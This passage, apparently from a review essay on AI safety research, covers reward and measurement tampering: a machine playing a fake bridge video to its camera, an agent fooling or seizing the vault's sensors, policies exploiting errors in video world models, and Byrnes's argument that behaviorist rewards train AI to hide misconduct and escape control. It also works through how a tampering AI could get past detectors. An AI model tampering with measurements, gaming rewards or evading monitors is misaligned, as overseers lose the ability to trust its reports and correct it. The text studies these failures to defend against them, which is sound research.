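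That is a reasonable suspicion, but the differences between the kinds of text are uncertain because there are so few seeds. The gain didn't carry over reliably to WebShop, where correct text raised success by 3 points with one seed and lowered it by 14 with another. When the eight-billion-parameter model was given correct text, success reached 85.0% with one seed and collapsed to zero with two others. Those collapses happened without any prediction reward, so the cancellation of λ can't explain them.

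### How far the result reaches

Wang, an independent researcher, is the preprint's only author. Most settings had a single run, all comparisons used models from the Qwen3 family, and the training budget was a quarter of what is usual for ALFWorld. Each check during training used only 32 episodes, so a single figure can be off by almost nine points. That matters when comparing 51.6% with 52.6%, but it can hardly account for a fall from 49.5% to 1.0% that recurred with three model sizes and in two environments.

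The collapses don't establish that rewarding accurate prediction is dangerous in general. Without the division by σ, the same bonus stayed as small as its designer intended and did no harm, and prediction accuracy stayed between 49% and 64%. Dividing by σ made the bonus the only objective in every group that failed, and most of a beginner's attempts fall in such groups.

Other projects have used prediction rewards successfully. Wang mentions RWML, which also worked in ALFWorld but rewarded predictions for being close in meaning to the real observation. Its developers warned that predicting the next state one token (a small piece of text) at a time can lead to collapse. Another project, VAGEN, rewards reasoning about the environment and computes advantages differently. Wang argues that neither success contradicts the explanation. Neither confirms it, though, because RWML's published results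 don't show how much its rewards varied within a group, and VAGEN's don't show whether it divides by σ.

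## The bridge-builder and the fake video: reward on a learned model of the world

Suppose engineers want a machine that builds bridges. They collect video clips, label the ones in which someone builds a bridge, and train a network to distinguish these from all other clips. The network then classifies the machine's own camera images, and its output serves as the reward. AI alignment researcher Abram Demski uses this example in *Stable Pointers to Value II* and points out that the machine could earn the reward by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its camera.

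The engineers can film a television in front of the camera and label that clip as a failure. But they can't think of every trick in advance, and the machine keeps learning while the network that judges it stays the same. Demski therefore considers an approach he calls model-utility learning. The machine first learns a model of the world, trained only to predict accurately. A classifier then scores the state of the world that the model infers from the images, rather than the images themselves.

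### Why the fake video scores low

An agent that plans ahead can judge a plan in several ways. A standard reinforcement learning agent, as Demski describes it, predicts how much reward it will receive. An *observation-utility agent* predicts what it will observe and scores those observations with its current scoring function. It gains nothing by rewriting that function, because it uses the current one to judge the plan to rewrite it. But if the function takes images as input, a video of a bridge still scores well. A *model-utility agent* applies its current scoring function to the predicted state of the world.

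In this invented example, honest building succeeds 90% of the time:

| Plan | Predicted reward | Current score of the predicted images | Current score of the predicted state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a bridge | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Play the video | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rewrite the scoring program so that it always returns 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the plan is to play the video, the model predicts a screen in front of the camera, images of a bridge from the camera, and no bridge over the river. The classifier scores the predicted state of the river, so the plan gets 0. For the same reason, a photograph over the lens earned the cleaning robot nothing under a reward on belief states, R(b). Nobody needs to have labelled this trick, since any plan that leaves the river empty gets a low score. But the machine's model does have to distinguish a bridge on a screen from a real one. If it treats everything on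 camera as real, the video counts as a bridge.

Hibbard gave this idea a mathematical form in his reply to the argument about the delusion box. His agent computes utility in two steps. After a history h of actions and observations, it picks the program q₀ that best explains them:

q₀ = argmax_q P(h | q) ρ(q)

Simpler programs get a higher prior probability ρ(q). The program has internal states that stand for things in the world. If z is a history of these states, the utility is

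u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) · u_q₀(h, z)

This works like R(b), but the agent has to learn the model first, so the designers can't know what variables the model will contain. Instead, they write a description, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and the agent looks for something in its model that matches John Smith and his health.

Hibbard compares this to his own motives. He cares about his dogs, and judges that they are happy in the kitchen even though he can't see them. When he watches a film, he sees things that aren't there, but he knows films are make-believe, so they don't change his beliefs about the real world.

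### An agent with a switch for false observations

Hibbard tested the idea on a world with three variables, s, r and v, each either true or false. At every step they change by these rules:

s_t = r_{t−1} xor v_{t−1}, with probability 0.99, and otherwise the opposite
r_t = s_{t−1}
v_t = r_{t−1}

"Xor" is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The agent observes s and v but not r. It also has a switch, a small delusion box, that replaces both observations with values the agent chooses. The agent scores 1 for each step on which, according to its model, it guesses r correctly.

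The agent learns how this world works during a training period. It sees the two visible values repeat a seven-step cycle, which two true-or-false variables can't produce on their own. When it turns the switch on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually continues as if nothing had interrupted it. Something the agent couldn't see must have tracked the cycle in the meantime, so the simplest model that fits includes a hidden variable. Hibbard argues that the agent will very probably learn the correct rules. The agent then matches the description "the variable I do not observe" to r.

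The agent always knows r when the switch is off, because r equals the value of s one step earlier. With the switch on, it has to extrapolate, and the random reversals of s add up. The rules imply that its guess is still right 95% of the time on the tenth step but only 66% on the hundredth. The false observations give it no benefit in exchange, so it leaves the switch off. Hibbard proves this result for an agent that has learned the correct model.

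The agent avoids false observations here only because it needs accurate ones to predict r. Hibbard notes that in a world without randomness, an agent with an accurate model could predict r forever and would place no extra value on observing. He also acknowledges that he has shown the approach to work only in examples, and that it can't work in an environment the designers know nothing about.

### Diamonds taped to the lens

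Everitt and colleagues studied the same remedy in their grid of rocks and diamonds. Here the reward depends on how many diamonds the agent sees in the goal area, and the agent sees only four tiles at a time. It can tape a small picture of a diamond over one part of its lens by visiting a special tile. With four pictures in place, it earns the highest reward as soon as it looks at the goal area, without moving any diamonds.

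If the agent tries to add a fifth picture, all of them come off and it can see normally again. So a model trained to predict future images does better if it tracks where the real diamonds are. A reward computed from this model can depend on the number of real diamonds and not on the pictures. Hibbard's agent learned about its hidden variable in much the same way, because its view could return to normal.

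This also limits the method. According to Everitt and colleagues, training a model only to predict observations encourages it to represent progress on the task only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress. If the bridge-builder permanently glued a screen over its only camera, its model could predict all later images just as well without representing the river. It is unclear how a classifier would label such a state.

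The incentive to tamper also depends on whether the agent and the reward function share a camera. An agent that blocks a shared camera loses information it needs for planning, but it can fool a separate one and still see clearly. Rewarding the agent's beliefs removes the separate camera, but Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent can get an undeserved reward by reaching belief states that the function misinterprets.

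### "Labelled as a bridge"

A classifier that learned from people's labels might not meet that condition. The engineers want it to learn "somebody builds a bridge", but Demski points out that it could learn "this is one of the situations that people recorded for this system and labelled as bridge-building". If all the labels are correct, both descriptions pick out the same clips. If people make mistakes, the unintended description fits better. With ten wrong labels among 1,000 clips, the intended description matches 990 labels and the unintended one matches all 1,000.

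More labels can't settle which description is right. The two differ on a bridge that nobody has labelled, but using that bridge as a training example means labelling it, and then both descriptions fit it. Only a clip with both a positive and a negative label could rule out "labelled as a bridge". The fake video is an easier problem, because a negative label on a clip of a television at least rules out that one trick.

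A commenter asked whether this was just overfitting, as when a machine that practised the piano in a green room treats the green room as part of the task. The two problems are similar, but footage from a red room would correct the piano mistake. Cohen and colleagues' argument about the apricot and the reward button is a closer parallel, because in both cases all the evidence about the goal arrives through one channel.

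The wrong description Demski has in mind is the particular situations that people recorded. It is hard to say what a machine that learned this description would do, because those situations lie in the past. Another commenter described a more alarming variant, in which the machine learns the category of things that would cause a person to include them among the examples. It might then produce images that would overpower the judgment of anyone who saw them, even if no one were still alive to see them.

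The objection shows that the labels fit both descriptions equally well, but not that the classifier will learn the wrong one. A model that has learned about rivers, steel and concrete may have a simple variable for bridges and none for the labelling process. The classifier would then very likely learn "bridge". A more capable model would also represent the engineers and their recordings, so the objection becomes more serious as the model improves.

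Demski suggests that people should judge the machine's hypotheses as well as its examples. They could classify made-up cases, including worlds where nobody evaluates bridges. For example, if a machine builds a span across a river on an imaginary planet without people, a person might call this bridge-building. Nobody on that planet labels anything, so the answer supports the hypothesis "bridge" over "labelled as a bridge". The machine would also learn to anticipate such answers when it chooses between hypotheses.

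Demski isn't sure exactly how this should work. People would need to understand the hypotheses they are judging, so somebody has to translate the machine's model into human terms, which he calls "its own pandora's box". In the comments, he suspects it may be better to learn what a person would want the machine to do in a situation than to learn which outcomes the person values. This idea is close to approval-directed agents, and it would also require explaining the machine's possible states of knowledge to a person.

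### When the model changes

Even a classifier that has learned the right concept can stop identifying it correctly when the machine's model changes. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model stores a 90% belief in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), while a later version stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads these numbers would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed.

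An agent that foresees this may try to keep its model from changing, because a changed model would lead it to pursue something else. Designers, however, usually want the model to improve. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent has no incentive to prevent changes if it plans as though it will go on using its current model. This result assumes that the reward function stays fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Even then, someone has to make sure that the reward function still works with the next version of the model.

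Demski would retrain the classifier on the original clips whenever the model changes, which keeps it accurate on those clips. But suppose the machine's early model represents only shapes, and a later one also represents forces. The machine can now distinguish a bridge that bears traffic from one that only reaches the other bank. If every bridge in the clips did both, retraining can't determine which the engineers meant. In Hibbard's approach, the match between a description and the model may also change as the agent learns. If nothing matches, the agent either fails or keeps looking.

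### Closing one's eyes to a spider

Steven Byrnes wants rewards to depend on an agent's internal representations for a different reason. In *Reward Function Design*, he calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. Nearly all rewards in the research literature are behaviorist. The curiosity reward is an exception because it depends on the errors of the agent's own model.

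Byrnes argues that behaviorist rewards teach an agent not to get caught, because designers who want to penalize lying and stealing can only penalize the cases they detect. When the agent steals unnoticed, it gets what it wanted, so training reinforces the stealing, and the agent becomes bolder and more skilful over time. Byrnes concludes that such rewards eventually produce AI that pretends to cooperate while it looks for chances to escape control.

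Byrnes's definition also covers the intended reward R*(s). An agent could not hide a theft from R*(s), so the argument concerns the rewards people can implement. He is again mostly thinking of a hypothetical AI that learns as a brain does, though he expects the same of future language models if their abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning.

He thinks human brains avoid the problem, at least partly, and uses a spider as an example. A big spider nearby is dangerous whether or not a person is looking at it. Evolution could build a detector for a spider in view, but it could not directly build one for a spider that a person only has reason to believe is there. If only a visible spider brought a negative reward, a person who saw one could get relief by closing their eyes, although the danger would be the same.

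At first, the person may still feel uneasy, because a hidden spider has a lot in common with a visible one. But if they learn only from reward, the unease fades and they learn to treat closing their eyes as a solution to spiders. In an invented example, the value of "eyes closed, spider near" starts at −0.8, every such moment brings a reward of 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and later rewards don't count. After 20 such moments, the value is −0.8 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ −0.10.

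Byrnes's remedy is to let the generalization happen before the reward. A learned predictor detects that the thought of a hidden spider resembles the sight of one, and triggers a real negative reward. Closing one's eyes then brings no relief, and the person still treats the hidden spider as dangerous. He suggests that compassion works similarly, since people can feel bad about a friend's suffering when the friend is far away. They also feel pride when they imagine that people they admire would approve of them. Byrnes calls the mechanism a rudimentary form of interpretability, which means working out what a network represents from its internal activity.

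He says he doesn't have all the answers, and much more is needed before anyone could build this. Designers would have to find the representation that means "a spider is near" or "I am deceiving someone", and keep track of it as the network changes. The predictor must also not learn to treat darkness as a sign that the spider has gone, or the same problem will recur in the predictor.

An agent rewarded for its thoughts might also find it easy to get the reward just by thinking. If the bridge-builder earns reward whenever its representation of a finished bridge is active, training can strengthen whatever activates that representation, including a false belief that the bridge is there. People can also come to hold false beliefs because they are rewarding, so I would not put much weight on Byrnes's claim that human social instincts show such rewards can work.

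### Planning with a model and training inside one

The false belief would not help Hibbard's agent. Its model is trained only to predict accurately and is not rewarded for overestimating how well a plan will turn out. The agent uses the model to compare plans before acting, and it rejects the plan to play a fake video because the model predicts that the river would still have no bridge.

An honest model can still make mistakes, such as overestimating the strength of cardboard. The agent may then build a cardboard bridge, because comparing many plans tends to pick out those that the model overrates. But the agent sees the bridge collapse, and the model can learn from that.

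When an agent instead practises inside its model, its reward depends on what the model predicts each action will lead to. If the model wrongly predicts that a loose grip will lift a cup, training makes the loose grip more frequent. No real cup falls during this practice, so nothing corrects the error. This can happen without the agent intending any deception or even representing that the cup would fall.

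Several robotics groups trained robots this way in 2026. Their world models are video generators, which take recent camera images and the robot's next movements and produce the images that should follow. Another network computes the reward from the generated images, so the reward is still a function of observations, R(o), but the observations now come from a model. These projects test learning inside a world model, but not Hibbard's proposal to score an inferred state. In a sense, the robots always practise in front of a fake video, so what they learn depends on how faithful the video is.

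### Robots that learned from false successes

Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) found in *PlayWorld* that video models trained on human demonstrations tend to show success where a real robot fails. This usually happens because people mostly record successful demonstrations, so the model has seldom seen a missed grasp and generates a successful one instead. Yin and colleagues therefore let a robot play with objects on its own, sometimes overnight, and collected 30 hours of footage with many more slips, collisions and missed grasps. Their model's predicted success rates for 18 policies had a correlation of 0.88 with the real rates.

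They then took policies that had learned from at most ten demonstrations and trained them further inside the model, rewarding each step by the increase in predicted progress. This improved success on the real robot by up to 65%. Training inside a model built from human demonstrations helped less. It became unstable as the policy exploited failures the model had missed, and success on the real robot then fell.

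In several runs inside the weaker models, the policy partly collapsed into actions that made little or no sense in reality but led to high reward in the generated video. To the experimenters' surprise, the resulting policies often still worked well on the real robot. Yin and colleagues hypothesize that the false situations never came up in reality, so the bad behavior learned in them did no harm, while the rest of the training was useful.

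But they also found that, with prolonged training, a policy could specialize in a narrow set of situations that the model wrongly scored as successes, so its predicted success rose while its real success fell. Yin and colleagues advise using trials with the real robot to decide when to stop training early, or keeping the policy close to the original. Relying on real trials seems sensible, but training in a model was supposed to reduce the need for them.

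### Shorter episodes and a retrained model

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses "hallucination" for a systematic mismatch between generated and real outcomes. It gives two reasons why this mismatch gets worse over time. First, the video model generates each new image from its own earlier ones, so small errors grow. Second, as the policy improves, it does things that were rare in the video model's training data.

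For the first problem, they start some practice episodes from real images recorded shortly before the point where the policy usually fails, so the video model has to generate only the critical part. For the second, they pause after a stage of training, collect new episodes with the improved policy, and train the video model on these too. Before this update, success in the generated episodes could keep rising while success in the actual environment lagged behind, but the gap was smaller afterwards.

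They checked the contribution of each remedy on two groups of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, where the simulator stood in for the real world:

| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| None inside a model, the original policy | 50.0% |
| Model trained on 1,500 episodes from the original policy | 75.8% |
| Model trained on 2,500 episodes from the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 original episodes and 1,000 from the improved policy | 82.5% |
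| The same, but practice always starts at the beginning of the task | 79.7% |

Another 1,000 episodes from the original policy added 1.7 points, while 1,000 from the improved policy added 6.7. So it matters whether the model was trained on the policy's current behavior, just as the reward models in the Atari games needed continuing feedback. But most of the gain came from training the policy in the model, without either update.

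### Discounting what looks false

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, keep the video model fixed and reduce the reward when a video looks unreliable. A separate network gives each short piece of generated video a hallucination score H between 0 and 1, and the reward R becomes

R̂ = (1 − αH) · R

where α sets the strength of the discount. To train this network, the researchers replayed recorded movements in the video model and compared the result with what the real camera had shown. The comparison combines four measures, including depth, motion and image quality. Chen and colleagues call the result a proxy that doesn't guarantee physical validity. A smooth, sharp video of a grasp that would never have held could still get a low H.

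The discount also has to survive GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. In this invented group of four attempts, simplified to one reward per attempt, one success is false and has H = 0.8, and a true success has H = 0.1:

| Attempt | Reward R | Advantage without discount | Advantage, α = 0.3 | Advantage, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False success | 1 | 0.87 | 0.65 | −0.18 |
| True success | 1 | 0.87 | 1.06 | 1.46 |
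| Each of two failures | 0 | −0.87 | −0.85 | −0.64 |

At α = 0.3, training still strengthens the false success, but less than the true one. At α = 1, it weakens the false success. But if the false success is the only success in its group, its advantage is 1.5 for any discount that leaves some reward, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the discount, as it cancelled the coefficient of the prediction bonus in the dark room. The method should therefore help most when the policy already succeeds fairly often.

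On three groups of LIBERO tasks, the average success rate was 63.7%, compared with 48.7% for the original policy and 60.9% for a version of WoVR without the retrained video model. Chen and colleagues chose α separately for each group, using 0.3 for two and 1 for the third, which probably makes their method look somewhat better than it is.

Both projects also tested their policies on real robots. WMPO, an earlier method, trains inside a video model without special protection against false successes.

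| Robot | Trials per method | Original policy | Comparison method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka Panda | 90 | 51.1% | 64.5% (WMPO) | 80.0% (WoVR) |
| AgileX Piper | 90 | 15.5% | 18.9% (WMPO) | 28.9% (WoVR) |
| G1 | 40 | 67.5% | 72.5% (WoVR) | 80.0% (HaWMPO) |

The gain on the Franka arm, from 46 successes to 72, is large enough to take seriously. On the G1, the three policies succeeded 27, 29 and 32 times out of 40, too close to rank with confidence, and Chen and colleagues call these results preliminary. Success rates also don't measure how often a policy still does something that works only in the video. Even so, the results on all three robots suggest that training on an imperfect model can help in reality, at least for short tabletop tasks.

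### How good does the model have to be?

One might hope that a good enough model would leave nothing to exploit. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this is nearly impossible under a strict definition. Let J_T(π) be the expected discounted reward of policy π in the true environment T, and J_T′(π) its expected reward in the model T′. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

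J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

Anyone who trusted the model would then replace the better policy with the worse one. The paper proves that such a pair always exists under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the reward function is the same in both environments.
- The available policies include an open set, meaning some policy together with all those that differ from it only slightly in their probabilities.
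- Neither environment is trivial, so the policies don't all have the same value in it.
- The two environments are not equivalent, so they don't rank all the policies in the same order.

The proof uses small changes to a policy. If every small change that raises the real value also raises the predicted value, the two rankings agree everywhere. Otherwise, some small change raises one value and lowers the other, so the two values rank the policies before and after that change in opposite order. Considering only good policies doesn't help, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies whose value is within any fixed distance of the best.

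The same argument also proves an earlier theorem about reward hacking when it is applied to two reward functions in one environment. So even with a perfect model of the river, a classifier that ranks policies slightly differently from the engineers would prefer a worse policy to a better one in at least one case.

"Somewhere" is an important qualification. The two policies might differ by a millionth of a point, and the theorem doesn't say that training would ever move from one to the other. The paper therefore adds a version in which both differences must exceed a threshold ε. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two environments give to any set of next states, over all states and actions. No reversal larger than ε is possible as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

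H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For ε = 1, the most an agent can earn in one step, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model that is off by at most 1% is then safe for 11 steps. To be safe for 100 steps, it can be off by only about 0.01%, so planning nine times as far requires a model almost a hundred times as accurate.

The guarantee is demanding because δ depends on the worst case. A video model that is nearly always right but shows one kind of failed grasp as a success every time has a δ close to 1. The theorem also doesn't yet cover continuous or partly hidden states, and a robot with a camera has both. But it is consistent with a result from Jiang and colleagues. When they started practice close to the point of failure, the policy depended on fewer generated steps and did better on the actual task.

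## The vault with several sensors: detecting tampered measurements

The engineers of the bridge-building machine had to find the part of its world model that represented a bridge. They could also have trained the model to answer questions about what it represents. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this idea in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. Their example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building in which an AI protects a diamond.

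The AI contains a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible series of actions, and generates the video the camera would record next. People rate these videos, a network learns to predict their ratings, and a search program picks the actions whose video has the highest predicted rating. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. The chosen sequence might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine.

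To predict correctly what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. In this sense, it has latent knowledge that the footage is false. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report such facts.

### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. This training could produce either of two reporters.

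A *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor stores what is at each position in space, the translator looks up the diamond's position and reports it in a category people use, such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". A *human simulator* instead works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

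| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | yes | yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | no | no |
| A robber takes it after clumsily covering the camera | no | no |
| A robber takes it and the camera shows a perfect forgery | no | yes |

People can label only the first three cases reliably, and the two reporters give identical answers in those cases, so training does not favour the translator. If people mislabel some examples, the simulator fits the labels better than the translator does, just as "labelled as a bridge" fitted the engineers' mistakes better than "bridge" did.

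A person who knows what really happened could supply harder examples. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that people could think of, and an operator secretly exploits number 9 and then labels the video. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 would miss the tampering, so a reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong. A reporter that simulates an observer who checks all 100 gets it right, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

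Christiano, Cotra and Xu also consider using AI assistants to improve people's understanding, but again describe a reporter that passes training and fails later. They reject a method if they find one plausible case where it fails, so their counterexamples don't show what training would usually produce. They think it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor has already done most of the computation needed.

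*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves part of this argument as a theorem. It shows that no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. In the paper's example, an AI answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rain and wind. Its developers have no measurement of sunshine, so their feedback can't depend directly on whether the sun shone. An agent that gives the answers its evaluators would accept can do as well in training as one that reports its own best guess.

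The word "certain" matters because the theorem doesn't establish how likely the dishonest outcome is. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine a network's internal activations as well as its answers.

### What more sensors buy

Designers can also add sensors to make the measurements harder to fake. In an invented example, the vault's AI earns 1 point if every sensor reports a diamond. If it guards the diamond, it succeeds 60% of the time. If it lets a robber take the diamond, it can try to fool each sensor separately, and each attempt succeeds 80% of the time.

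With a single sensor, cheating is worth 0.8 and guarding 0.6, so the AI cheats. With three independent sensors, cheating is worth only 0.8³ ≈ 0.51, so it guards the diamond. Also, 48% of attempts to cheat fool some of the sensors but not all of them, and the contradictory readings reveal that something is wrong. Both benefits shrink as the AI gets better at cheating:

| Chance of fooling one sensor | Chance of fooling all three | Chance of contradictory readings | Sensors needed before guarding pays better |
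|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51.2% | 48.0% | 3 |
| 90% | 72.9% | 27.0% | 5 |
| 99% | 97.0% | 3.0% | 51 |

Now suppose all the sensors send their readings to one computer, and the AI has a 70% chance of taking it over. If the AI succeeds, it replaces all the readings at once, so cheating is worth at least 0.7 whether there are three sensors or 300. If it fails, every sensor correctly reports an empty vault, so the readings agree either way. The number of sensors matters much less than whether they share a weak point.

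Christiano, Cotra and Xu favour having many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them. Sensors might stop working against more capable systems, and they think it's dangerous to need ever more of them to protect a diamond from the AI guarding it. Extra data also helps only if someone can interpret it. Friedl and colleagues mention a drone that streams all its data, both camera images and laser distance measurements, to a person who can't read the laser data. The drone may still be able to detect what is in front of it much better than the person can.

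### Four tests from 2023

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for testing whether a detector can use a model's internal knowledge of tampering. Each example consists of a text, several true-or-false measurements, and a hidden label that records whether the desired outcome occurred. When all the measurements are positive, the example is a *real positive* if the outcome occurred and a *fake positive* if it didn't.

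| Dataset | Text | Measurements | A fake positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Python code in which a protector and a robber change a list that initially contains a diamond | the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness, and whether its printout mentions a diamond | the robber takes the diamond, but a hard rock and two altered functions keep every reading positive |
| Generated stories | GPT-4's story about an AI that must reach a profit target | what an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank, and in the transaction records | the AI plans a copy of the website, synthetic voices and forged records |
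| Text properties | a passage and a list of rules for revising it, each with a condition | whether the revised passage contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | the last rule's condition doesn't hold, but other rules add similar things |
| Function correctness | a short program and its test cases | the result of each test | a program that should add two numbers doubles the first, and the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 |

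The vault code also allows tampering through a weak point the sensors share, because one action can replace the whole vault with a fake that has a diamond's properties.

Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and a wider untrusted part, where they may not. This imitates the situation where people understand an AI's early behaviour but not what it does after further training. The detector can use the texts and measurements from both parts, but not the hidden labels of the untrusted part.

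The score, called AUROC, is the probability that the detector ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. If the detector's outputs for real and fake positives followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 that let through 5% of the fakes would reject about a third of the real positives. With an AUROC of 0.985, it would reject about 8%.

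### How the detectors work

All the methods start from a pretrained language model. The two baselines fine-tune it to predict whether all the measurements are positive, using either the trusted part alone or both parts. Most of the other methods take a model that has learned to predict the measurements and add a *probe*, a simple linear classifier that reads its internal activations:

- **Probing for evidence of tampering** trains the probe to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones with contradictory measurements. The hope is that it will also recognize tampering that fooled every measurement.
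- **Dirtiness probing** looks only at examples with all measurements positive, and trains the probe to tell trusted from untrusted ones. This works if fake positives look stranger than real ones.
- **Probing after concept erasure** removes the information about whether all the measurements are positive from the activations, then trains the probe on trusted examples. What remains may be the truth about the diamond.
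- **Exclusion fine-tuning** adjusts the whole model. It stops training the prediction "all measurements are positive" on untrusted examples where this is true, so that the model may keep linking this prediction to the diamond but not to signs of tampering.

Roger and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden labels as an upper bound. On the diamond dataset, probing for evidence scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. A simplified version of exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.90, which casts doubt on the intended explanation of why exclusion fine-tuning works.

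| Dataset | Best method | Compared with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | probing for evidence | described inconsistently |
| Generated stories | probing for evidence | well below a nearly perfect ceiling |
| Text properties | probing for evidence | below |
| Function correctness | a baseline | far below |

The paper itself is inconsistent. Its results section says that no method came close to the ceiling on the diamond dataset, but its summary table says that four did.

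The diamond result may also depend little on understanding Python. When the experimenters replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters, the scores hardly changed, so the models seem to have relied mostly on other patterns in the data. In the stories, GPT-4 supplied both the measurements and the "truth", so the hidden labels are a model's judgments.

### Why this might be easier than eliciting knowledge in general

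Roger and colleagues give two reasons to expect that detecting tampering is easier than eliciting other hidden facts. First, failed tampering can leave evidence. If an AI hacks only one of two cameras, their footage no longer matches, whereas an honest attempt to guard a diamond usually fails in a way that both cameras show. Second, measurements agree in a real positive because the diamond is there, and in a fake positive because someone has arranged for them to agree. A model that predicts the measurements well may compute these two cases differently.

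They call this view "quite speculative". They aren't sure that the idea of leftover evidence is fully coherent, or that every kind of tampering leaves evidence. An AI that takes over the sensors' shared computer might leave none. The approach also has trouble with tampering by outsiders. If an AI successfully protects the sensors from hackers, a detector might still flag the hackers' attempt and wrongly count it against the AI.

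The results partly fit the argument about leftover evidence. The methods did worse on the text properties and function correctness datasets, where failed tampering leaves no strong evidence. But on function correctness, the model could barely predict the test results, which would explain the poor scores there just as well.

The probe for evidence, which had been the best method, failed on a variant of the stories dataset where each text also stated whether the auditor would find contradictions or other evidence of tampering. Roger and colleagues suggest that the probe had learned to detect whether the overseer would find evidence, instead of whether there was tampering. The human simulator makes the same substitution, so contradictory measurements don't remove the ambiguity that makes ELK hard. Training a whole model from scratch to predict the evidence worked much better, with some versions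 scoring between 0.90 and 0.95.

Even a perfect detector would cover only outcomes that people can measure soon after the AI acts. It could reveal that a power-plant AI had hacked its electricity meters, but it wouldn't help people judge research whose value becomes clear only when the whole problem is solved.

### Higher scores in 2025

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, reran probing for evidence on two of the datasets. It scored 0.985 on the diamond and 0.961 on the stories, up from the 0.95 and 0.86 they quote for 2023, though Roger and colleagues give 0.93 for the diamond. Daniels and colleagues suspect that chance differences in training explain the increase and warn against comparing the two sets of results directly, so the increase is not good evidence that detection improved between 2023 and 2025.

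Their own method, ACE, doesn't need the untrusted measurements. It trains two classifiers that must both fit the trusted labels. On the unlabelled examples where the two already disagree most, training makes them disagree more confidently. Ideally, one classifier learns to predict whether the diamond is there, and the other whether the measurements are positive. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the diamond dataset and beat the baselines by a wide margin on the stories, though the probe scored higher on both.

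ACE doesn't learn from contradictions, so it could be useful against an AI that never leaves a failed attempt behind. But the designers have to assume a minimum share of examples on which the two concepts differ. Daniels and colleagues assumed 10%, which was about the true share of fake positives, but a designer wouldn't normally know this figure. The classifiers can also disagree about something irrelevant, such as the style of a story.

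### When the detector becomes part of the reward

Both studies used fixed datasets, and neither trained an agent to evade a detector. Roger and colleagues call this a limitation and propose testing detectors against reinforcement learning agents that have an incentive to evade them.

Suppose the AI in the vault example now gets its point only if all the sensors report a diamond and the detector raises no alarm. With the bell curves described above and an AUROC of 0.93, the detector accepts 67% of real positives and 5% of fakes. The expected reward for guarding the diamond falls from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.67 ≈ 0.40, while the expected reward for taking over the shared computer falls from 0.7 to 0.7 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04. Guarding the diamond now has the higher expected reward, which extra sensors could not achieve.

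But some kinds of tampering get past the detector. If each kind has an independent 5% chance of doing so, an AI that tries 100 kinds has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one that works. Suppose it finds a way of taking over the computer that never triggers the alarm. Cheating is then worth 0.7 again, compared with 0.40 for guarding. The detector's AUROC on the original dataset would still be 0.93, but that figure would be outdated, like the screenshot judge's old error rates.

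Retraining the detector on recent behaviour should help, but the reward can also leave it short of training data. An AI that loses reward when measurements contradict each other learns to avoid the contradictions that probing for evidence needs as examples. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could write examples of partial tampering, or developers could train a version of the model to tamper in a safer test environment. They also suggest combining several detectors, which helps most if the detectors miss different kinds of tampering.

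The researchers accept some tampering during training, provided that the detector learns from its mistakes and drives the tampering rate towards zero. That wouldn't be enough if a single action could do irreversible harm. Their detectors can judge a plan before anyone carries it out, because they need only the plan's text and the model's activations. However, this advance check adds little protection if the detector tends to fail on the same plans an AI would use to try to take control.

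## Language models that grade themselves: separating the measurement from the reward

Designers can try to catch an agent that has falsified a measurement by using a tampering detector. They can also arrange training so that a false measurement earns the agent nothing. In the simplest case, the agent controls the measurement completely. Africa and Ting had language models answer a question, grade their own answer between 0 and 1, and receive that grade as their reward.

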